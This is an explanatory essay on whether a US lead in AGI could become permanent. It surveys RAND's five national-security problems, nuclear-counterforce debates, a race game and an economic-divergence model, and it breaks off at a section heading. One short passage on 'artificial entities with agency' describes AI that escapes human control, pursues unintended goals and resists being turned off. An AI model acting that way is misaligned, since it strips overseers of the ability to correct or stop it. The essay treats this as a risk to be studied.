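# What national security think tanks say about making a US lead in AGI permanent

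## The claim of a permanent lead and RAND's five problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Since 2024, US strategists, officials and AI companies have argued over whether the first country to build such systems would gain superiority over its rivals, and whether it would last. Much of the argument has come from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long advised the US military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and writers in the journal *Foreign Affairs* have also contributed.

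Whether a lead in AGI can become permanent matters for policy, because a government might accept large risks to get a permanent lead but would gain much less from the same risks if the lead faded in a few years. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect similar language from Meta's chief executive and from President Trump.

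First-mover advantage is what a country gains by reaching AGI before its rivals, and it may be temporary. Lock-in means turning a temporary lead into one that rivals cannot undo. A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. A country could have a first-mover advantage for years without locking it in. It could also hold a decisive strategic advantage for a few months and lose it by choosing not to use it.

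### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strong form of the claim in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade if a government set them to work on weapons. A lead of one to three years in AI would then become a lead of decades in military technology. Aschenbrenner's example of such a lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with perhaps 20 to 30 years of technological advantage destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems take over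 AI research and rapidly improve their own successors (an "intelligence explosion").

The Gulf War comparison supports only part of this. The coalition's members had spent decades designing, building and training with their weapons, so the war is evidence about a gap in fielded arms, not about whether a lead in AI would produce such a gap within a year or two. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow that process. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, but other analysts think it will not. The victory also did not give Washington lasting control over Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, until a second invasion.

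Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead is not guaranteed, because China could build more power generation and data centers, and could steal the key algorithms or the trained model itself from poorly defended American laboratories. He therefore calls for a "healthy lead" of about two years. The United States could use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that the systems remain under control. The rest would give it bargaining power. Once it became clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted a nonproliferation regime and safety norms.

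Aschenbrenner models this deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he calls the only path shown to work, but the precedent is weaker than he claims. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not use it to stop the Soviet program. By the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had the bomb, including the Soviet Union and China. The treaty let these existing powers restrict newcomers. Aschenbrenner's plan would be harder to achieve because the main rival would have to accept the restriction itself.

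Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a more modest claim in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It puts the best US models at least several months ahead of China's and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" if they act soon. The argument is based on computing power. According to an analysis the paper cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much aggregate computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models do a growing share of the research that produces the next ones. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by gaining access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers, and by distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. It argues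 that preventing both would widen the gap.

This is a much smaller claim than permanent dominance, despite the phrase "lock in." In Anthropic's favorable scenario, China still acquires the capabilities that American laboratories release in 2028, but does so in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. The lead it describes is a delay imposed on a rival that keeps advancing, and the delay lasts as long as governments keep enforcing export controls. Such a delay would produce lasting superiority only if the leader used those 12 to 24 months to do something the follower could not later reverse. Anthropic does sketch a cycle in which a lead attracts allies and customers, who then strengthen the lead, but the cycle is part of a scenario and Anthropic does not estimate its strength. (RAND tries to model this kind of feedback in its later work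 on "decisive economic advantage.") Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors.

The claim of a permanent lead assumes that a country can get ahead, stay ahead, and use its lead to enforce rules on others. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. Amadori and colleagues describe how believers in what they call the "dominance doctrine" connect the three. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on the quality of those systems, so the leader improves fastest and any gap can only grow. The leader uses this advantage to develop new weapons and defenses, then halts every other AI program by threat or by force.

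The weak point in this chain is staying ahead. The gap grows without limit only if the leader's own AI determines how fast it progresses and the follower cannot copy the results. Chips, electricity and slow physical experiments could limit the leader's progress instead, although proponents reply that advanced AI would speed up chip design and production too. Copying is a more awkward problem for the argument, because Aschenbrenner himself expects China to steal the essential algorithms unless American laboratories become far more secure. A stolen model would give the follower years of the leader's compounded progress.

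### The five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper that placed first-mover advantage within a broader set of dangers. Mitre presented its content to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that March in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He defines AGI as human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This definition includes superintelligence but is not limited to it, whereas Aschenbrenner's claim about military dominance concerns superintelligence only. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable." If nobody can tell when a laboratory crosses it, no government can be certain that it got there before its rival.

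**Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly enable a military capability so effective that it gives its first owner a significant advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike," adapted from a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that leaves the enemy unable to hit back. Here, an AI system finds and exploits so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy cannot retaliate in kind. Mitre asks senators to imagine a company announcing a model that can do the work of one million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers, "at the touch of a button." Finding software flaws takes skilled labor, and a sudden surplus of it could upset the balance between attack and defense.

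Mitre claims only that such a weapon could disrupt the military balance in key theaters, create proliferation risks and speed up the race. None of these effects amounts to control over every rival, and a rival that can't retaliate with cyberattacks could still retaliate by other means, above all with nuclear weapons. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk that Mitre gave to a Defense Department program that June, states that no wonder weapon existed at the time.

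The cyber example has become less hypothetical since then. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. With Mythos Preview's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is still far from disabling a major power's ability to respond. The same capability also helps defenders, and because anyone can download an updated browser, the fixes protect Chinese users as well as American ones. A first mover in cyber may have a great advantage that shrinks as everyone patches their software.

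**Systemic shifts in power.** Wide use of AGI could shift the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Mitre points to several long-standing military contests that AGI could tilt. One is between hiders and finders. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by staying hidden, while an opponent uses sensors and analysts to locate them. Another is between precision and mass, meaning a few accurate, expensive weapons against many cheap ones. A third is between centralized and decentralized command.

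Mitre does not predict which side AGI would favor in any of these contests. AGI could help the finders by improving the analysis of sensor data, but it could also help the hiders by improving deception. Cheap autonomous drones might favor mass over precision, which would benefit the country that manufactures more, and that could well be China. A systemic shift could therefore work against the country that invented the technology. Mitre's central point here is that in the history of military innovation, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied it, adopting a technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough.

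**Nonexperts with dangerous weapons.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides an amateur through the specific steps of making a weapon of mass destruction or virulent malware. Mitre notes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but says AI agents may also help with the practical tasks. A lead over China offers little protection, because the threat comes from individuals and small groups. Aschenbrenner sees this spread of destructive power as a main reason for a nonproliferation regime.

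**Artificial entities with agency.** An AGI might operate beyond human control, pursue goals its designers did not intend, and resist being turned off. This possibility undermines the idea of a national lead, which assumes that the country that builds an AGI also controls it. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption is the main division between people who expect the first builder to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control of AGI.

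The problem of **instability** is that the race itself could cause a war. Mitre argues that governments will act on what they believe about AGI and each other's intentions, so the perception of a first-mover advantage "could become as critical as the technology itself." A state that thinks its rival is close to a decisive capability has a reason to attack early, even if the capability would never have worked.

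Other analysts have since developed this point. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller distinguishes the actual strategic situation from how it is perceived and argues that stability depends on the perception. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), treating the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage as itself a security risk to the United States. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to damage and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first.

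### How the problems pull against one another

The problems on this list call for different policies. If AGI might produce a wonder weapon, a government has reason to hurry. If it might bring a systemic shift, the government has reason to spend on training, procurement and reorganization, even if that means somewhat less progress at the frontier. And because AGI could cause instability, the government has reason to avoid convincing anyone that whoever reaches it first will win everything.

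Part of the conflict is a factual disagreement about how quickly a new AI capability becomes usable military power. Being first helps most with cyber weapons, since software needs no factory and little time to deploy. Most other kinds of military power need equipment, trained people and new procedures. Anthropic expects a regime to field new capabilities "in weeks, not years," and gives coordinating drone swarms as an example, but a government can do that in weeks only if it already owns the drones. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for having slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. SMA's summary of Mitre's talk similarly links a possible decisive strategic advantage to being the first country to adopt and deploy AGI successfully, which need not be the country that invents it.

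Mitre stressed in the same talk that progress on one problem may make another worse. Suppose Washington takes the danger of a Chinese wonder weapon seriously and starts a large program to find such a weapon first. Mitre himself recommends something close to this in a video that accompanies the testimony, where he says government should look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon." Chinese intelligence would probably notice the data centers, the budgets and the hiring, but it could not see the results, so Beijing would have to plan for the chance that the search succeeds. If it expected to be helpless afterwards, it would have a reason to sabotage or bomb the data centers beforehand, even if the American program was making no progress. Greater secrecy would not necessarily help, because Beijing would have less information and more room to fear the worst. *Equilibrium Strategies on the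 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) later modeled strategic interactions of this kind as a game.

Situational Awareness contains the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes while there is still time to disable an enemy's AI clusters. Yet his proposed deal depends on China recognizing that it has lost and agreeing to negotiate. China would have to recognize this only after losing the means to strike, because any earlier sign of an American victory would be a reason to strike sooner. Safety also competes with speed. A six-month pause to prevent loss of control would erase a two-month lead but leave 18 months of a 24-month lead.

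Mitre and Predd do not resolve these conflicts. They give no probabilities for any of the five problems, and they do not say whether a country could lock in a lead in AGI. They write that AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon and "might" shift the balance of power. Mitre offered the list to the Senate as a rubric for judging whether the next National Defense Strategy takes AGI into account. The RAND paper therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that an American lead could be permanent.

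In 2025, two other RAND researchers, Chase and Marcellino, used the five problems to examine the incentives of the United States and China. According to RAND's newsletter, they think the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but both would also have incentives to reduce risk and cooperate. They do not expect cooperation to emerge by itself, and they want Washington to start diplomacy now.

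## A decisive weapon, nuclear deterrence and the race to be first

Even a powerful new weapon would give its owner control over a nuclear-armed rival only if the rival could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this a condition of any decisive military advantage from superintelligence. They add that military capability would have to grow extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up by building their own systems, or interfere once they saw where the project was heading. They grant both conditions for the sake of argument, without claiming that superintelligence would meet them, because anyone who wants the United States to race has to assume them. They then argue that a race on those terms would be extremely dangerous.

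A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. It lets weak states resist much stronger ones. The political scientist James Fearon gives North Korea as an example in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published in September 2025 with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous to attempt. The United States has also been unable to stop the North Korean weapons program, despite its huge advantage in warheads and everything else. Fearon argues that even massive economic growth from AGI would not change this kind of standoff.

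### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could remove a country's second-strike capability: destroy its whole arsenal at once, disable the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defenses that stop the retaliation.

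Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, combines all of these into one plan and argues that AI could make it feasible. The plan needs AI that automates most programming and much engineering design, which Pimpale expects in the mid-2030s, but not superintelligence. The necessary satellites, interceptors and precise missiles rely on known technology but are too expensive at the scale required, and AI would cut their cost.

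The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most of the defender's nuclear weapons sit in places the attacker knows: silos, submarine ports, bomber bases, and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their truck-mounted launchers. Only a handful of submarines would be hidden at sea, and the attacker would need better surveillance to find them. Missiles fired from submarines near the defender's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a counterstrike. Cyberattacks and strikes on the leadership would delay the counterstrike further.

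Missile defense would then have to stop whatever survived. Pimpale notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If AI cut costs, a superpower might afford thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead could reach this position in two to five years.

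Some historical evidence supports the idea that second-strike forces are less secure than their reputation. According to Pimpale, a secret US study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. But the United States never tried to use this advantage, and the advantage did not give Washington control over Moscow.

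### The case that it could not

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Winter-Levy points out that the search area is tens of millions of square miles, that seawater blocks radar, and that modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them. But the defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its real submarines close to home, where its own sensor networks protect them.

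The attacker also has to find all of a rival's submarines at the same moment. Suppose the rival has five at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 77 percent chance of destroying all five. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. A missile defense that stopped 99 percent of those would still let two through. China's submarines carry fewer, which makes the attacker's task easier, but the threat of one warhead hitting one city may be enough to deter an attack.

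Mobile launchers are easy targets only while they stay in their garrisons. Once a government suspects an attack, it can send them out to hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still locate most of them, but concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

Fearon argues that disabling command systems only gives an attacker time, because the warheads would still exist. The attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, and protect the remaining radio links with random codes printed on paper.

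Fearon is even more skeptical of near-perfect missile defense. A country under attack could retaliate with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China.

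Fearon also objects, more generally, that nobody could test the plan. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that have to work together the first time, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani makes a similar point by imagining an adviser who tells the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. If the president ordered a strike and the claim was wrong, China could retaliate against American cities.

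The two sides disagree mainly about speed. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to keep up, though Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could change that. Fearon would concede only if AGI allowed something like targeted mind control, and he objects that policy becomes impossible to discuss if one may assume any capability at all.

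The skeptics have the better argument if the US lead is the size most strategists discuss. Pimpale's two to five years is longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. During that time the attacker would have to put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit without alarming anyone. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as a space data center, but a spy could expose the plan, and the defender could then send out its launchers and submarines without any new technology. An attacker that wanted superiority over every rival would also have to disarm Russia and China at about the same time. However, much of the relevant information is secret, and a large enough jump in AI could shorten all these timelines.

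A partial improvement in first-strike capability could still be dangerous. Fearon thinks that a premeditated attack would remain unlikely, but that in an intense crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike and feel pressure to strike first.

### Disagreements among the RAND and Perry World House authors

Fearon concludes that neither wonder weapons nor a systemic shift in power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also doubt that being first would be decisive, because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Even a country with a real lead would not know how large it was or how long it would last, so it would hesitate to try anything dramatic.

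Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that one country could set the rules for others, because they think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialized factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. By contrast, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that a few companies, including Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, supply most advanced AI chips. He argues that governments could use this concentration to monitor AI projects and make access to chips conditional on safety standards.

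This disagreement matters for lock-in because control over chips is the main way a leader could hold others back without violence. DeepSeek's success does not settle the disagreement, since the chip controls may have failed because no choke point exists or because Chinese laboratories got around them, as Anthropic argues. Brundage, like Aschenbrenner, expects rivals to steal American models unless security improves. Those rivals would then mainly lack the computing power to run the models.

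Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments can't tell how far their rivals have come. A faster race could then be safer, if governments can observe one another's progress. Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents and wars, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state may feel it has to strike before a rival neutralizes its nuclear deterrent. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's proposal depends on transparency, but a government that expects a permanent advantage from winning has a strong reason to hide its progress.

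Karl Mueller suggests that China might not attack American AI projects because it may plan to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratories would destroy what China hoped to steal. China would have less reason to hold back if American claims of a permanent lead convinced it that it couldn't catch up. Mueller therefore advises the leader in the race not to oversell AGI's military potential.

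### What rivals do before the lead is secure

A rival that fears losing its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack early. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might use only cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. A country racing to build superintelligence could avoid such an attack if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, or if it kept the project secret, which is unlikely because the project would have to be so large. Rivals might also choose not to attack if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the leader could not be confident of winning.

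*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect those states to sabotage its project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the idea for RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

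A rival can also respond by speeding up its own program. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this choice as a game between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risks, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one country builds AGI. This first mover receives a payoff A, and the other country receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

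Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Now suppose the rival accelerates. Both countries will pay c whatever happens, so accelerating brings the same gain at no extra cost. A country should therefore always race against a rival that races. It should also race against a cautious rival if

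(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The table works through two cases with made-up numbers. In both, x is 0.3 and c is 1.

| Expected payoffs | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 10, B = 2 | 6 each | 6.6 for the racer, 3.4 for the other | 5 each |
| A = 8, B = 4 | 6 each | 5.8 for the racer, 4.2 for the other | 5 each |

In the top row, the gain from racing against a cautious rival is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than the 1 lost by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of the 6 they would each get if both held back. In the bottom row, the gain is only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

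The total prize is 12 in both rows, and the danger of rushing is the same. The rows differ only in how unequally the countries expect to share the prize. Because A and B are expectations about a technology that does not exist yet, a belief in lock-in is enough to start the race. If both countries believe the top row but the bottom row is true, they still race, and each gets 5 on average instead of 6.

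Changing those beliefs would not be enough to stop the race. In the bottom row, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will do the same. (In general, the required confidence is the gain from racing divided by c.) Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that countries need ways to verify restraint.

In another version, the countries choose again every round, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it arrives, both collect ordinary returns from AI. With the top row's numbers and p at 90 percent, restraint is stable if mutual caution yields at least 0.07 more per round than racing alone. If p falls to 50 percent, caution has to yield at least 0.6 more, so cooperation gets harder as AGI seems closer.

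Katzke and Futerman think the real situation resembles the coordination game, which they call a "trust dilemma." They argue that the danger grows with the prize, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. In RAND's model, the prize and the danger are independent. With x at 0.3, racing is the dominant choice only if c is less than a fifth of the gap between A and B. If a belief in superintelligence makes both c and that gap ten times larger, the result of the comparison is the same. People who argue for racing because the prize is so large therefore also need to show that the danger does not grow with it.

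The model leaves out a good deal. Its two countries are identical and agree about the risks and rewards, whereas the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about putting them to wide use. Exactly one country builds AGI in the model, but in reality neither might, or both might do so a few months apart, which would make the gap between A and B much smaller. The cost c is the same whether one country rushes or both do. The countries also cannot steal from or attack each other, the responses that worry Katzke, Futerman and Mueller. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the values, so the model shows how beliefs about a first-mover advantage could produce a race, but not which of the two games the United States and China are playing.

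### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims to make the outcome of the race matter less through protective measures for the American AI industry and armed forces. The steps that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired the strategy, which they say is neither a plan to win the race nor one to slow it down.

The preparations Rideout proposes would raise B, the payoff in the game for coming second. A country that expects to survive a rival's AGI has less reason to rush, and it can begin these preparations without a treaty. But American preparations would raise B only for the United States. China would still have reasons to race unless it made similar preparations or came to trust American intentions.

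Resilience also costs money before anyone knows whether it will be needed. In the 2025 collection, Mueller warned that an attacker can strike whichever weak point the defender has left unprotected, and that private companies may resist giving up efficiency for security. He also noted that a country cannot both protect its AI industry as much as possible and leave it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. Still, most of these measures add little offensive power, so they should alarm China less than a search for a wonder weapon would.

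RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots," an exercise exploring how a president's advisers might handle such a race. Participants first learned from simulated intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. They had to advise the president how to respond, in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser.

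Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Views on that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered steps that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

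This fits the prediction that beliefs about lock-in drive behavior, but it is modest evidence. Participants who favored confrontation with China before the exercise may have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage. Participants also had no way to check that belief during the crisis, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI breakthrough would give its owner a durable lead.

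## RAND's model of a self-reinforcing economic lead

Whether a lead in AGI lasts depends partly on whether the gap between leader and follower tends to shrink or grow after the initial advantage ends. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) models this mathematically. Sytsma uses the title term for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It concerns income, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns the ability to impose one's will on others.

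Historically, some leads have eroded and others have grown. In a short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that Britain lost its industrial lead despite trying to keep it, and that the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. But some countries never caught up. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. China is much more like the countries that caught up with Britain than like Mali, so the historical record counts against a permanent American lead, and anyone who expects one has to explain why AGI would work differently.

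### How the gaps feed one another

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centers and energy needed to run AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means a twofold lead, and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead.

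Together these determine the gap in income per person, Δy. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, Δy is Δx + Δz. A version of the model with slower investment adds a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories and equipment, which takes time to open up. When AI hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of an income gap but cannot prevent it.

The leader begins with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. After that advantage fades, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

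- change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz
- change in Δz = λz·Δz + ρ·Δx
- change in Δh = λh·Δh + μ·Δy

The λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A λx of −0.15, for example, means that imitation closes the technology gap at 15 percent a year. The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much of the extra income goes into more hardware.

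When deployment outpaces hardware, another term in the model slows deployment. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation.

### Three ways a lead can grow

The simplest way for a lead to reinforce itself is for AI to speed up its own improvement. If the leader's better systems accelerate its research by more than the follower gains from imitation, λx is positive and the technology gap widens by itself. In RAND's model, a positive λx produces a growing lead whatever the other values are.

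A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through a loop between deployment and learning. Wide use of AI produces data and experience, which improve the technology, which encourages wider use. The loop wins if it is stronger than the forces closing the two gaps:

βρ > λx × λz

Suppose, for illustration, that the technology gap closes at 0.15 a year and the deployment gap at 0.20. The threshold is then 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead fades. If both are 0.20, the product is 0.04 and the lead grows, but only at about 2.7 percent a year, doubling in roughly 26 years. The gaps are logarithms, so a doubling turns a 30 percent lead into 69 percent.

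A lead can therefore be self-reinforcing and still grow too slowly to matter strategically. The fading lead also shrinks slowly, taking about 30 years to halve. After 20 years, a 30 percent lead would become 56 percent in the growing case and 18 percent in the fading one. In the first few years, a government would struggle to tell whether its lead was growing or fading.

To illustrate the same loop with larger values, Sytsma sets β and ρ at 0.9 and both closing rates at 0.20. With unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gap would then double about once a year. Nobody knows which values are realistic because, according to Sytsma, β and ρ have no empirical precedent.

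The last route is the reinvestment of income in hardware. It matters when a shortage of chips or power limits how much AI a country can use. The leader spends its extra income on data centers, runs more AI, learns from it, and earns more. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The low end reflects spending on cloud computing in late 2025, and the high end is a wartime level of mobilization. If the technology gap again closes at 0.15 a year and the hardware gap at 0.20, the lead grows when β is above 0.15 with μ at 0.10, or above 0.45 with μ at 0.05. With μ at 0.003, β would have to be almost 10, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. On these numbers, reinvestment creates a lasting lead only if the leader devotes a large part of its economy to AI.

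The loop also assumes that extra income pays for the hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI companies currently fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A follower whose government or investors were willing to lose money for years could keep building data centers despite its lower income.

### What the simulations found

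Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Each run drew its other values at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. λx ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. The deployment gap closed at a rate of 0.09 to 0.36 a year.

The lead grew in about 79 percent of the runs. In 2,024 runs, or 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that gap. In the other 28 percent, the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader's income by year 20 was on average 1.3 times the follower's. Gaps of that size exist between rich countries today without one dominating another.

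Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 runs, and the loop between deployment and learning accounted for only two because hardware shortages usually limited the growth of deployment. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

A longer initial advantage made the eventual gap larger. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a 3-month advantage and 62 percent after a 24-month one. But the lead faded in about 20 percent of runs however long the advantage lasted, because in the model's equations the size of the starting gap does not affect whether it grows or shrinks. In this model, a 24-month lead, the most that Anthropic hopes for, is no more likely to last than a 3-month lead.

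The percentages depend on the ranges, above all the range for λx, and are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is positive, and a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had to diverge regardless of the other values. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so reached a hundredfold gap. If Sytsma had capped λx at zero, the headline figure would have been about 5 percent instead of 51.

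The upper limit of 0.50 has little evidence behind it. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speedup remains after imitation. The result is a difference between two growth rates, which would add a constant amount to the logarithmic gap each year. The model instead multiplies this difference by the size of the gap, so larger leads grow faster, without limit. Sytsma acknowledges that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, some of these runaway leads would level off at a very large but finite size.

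### Would self-improving AI widen the gap?

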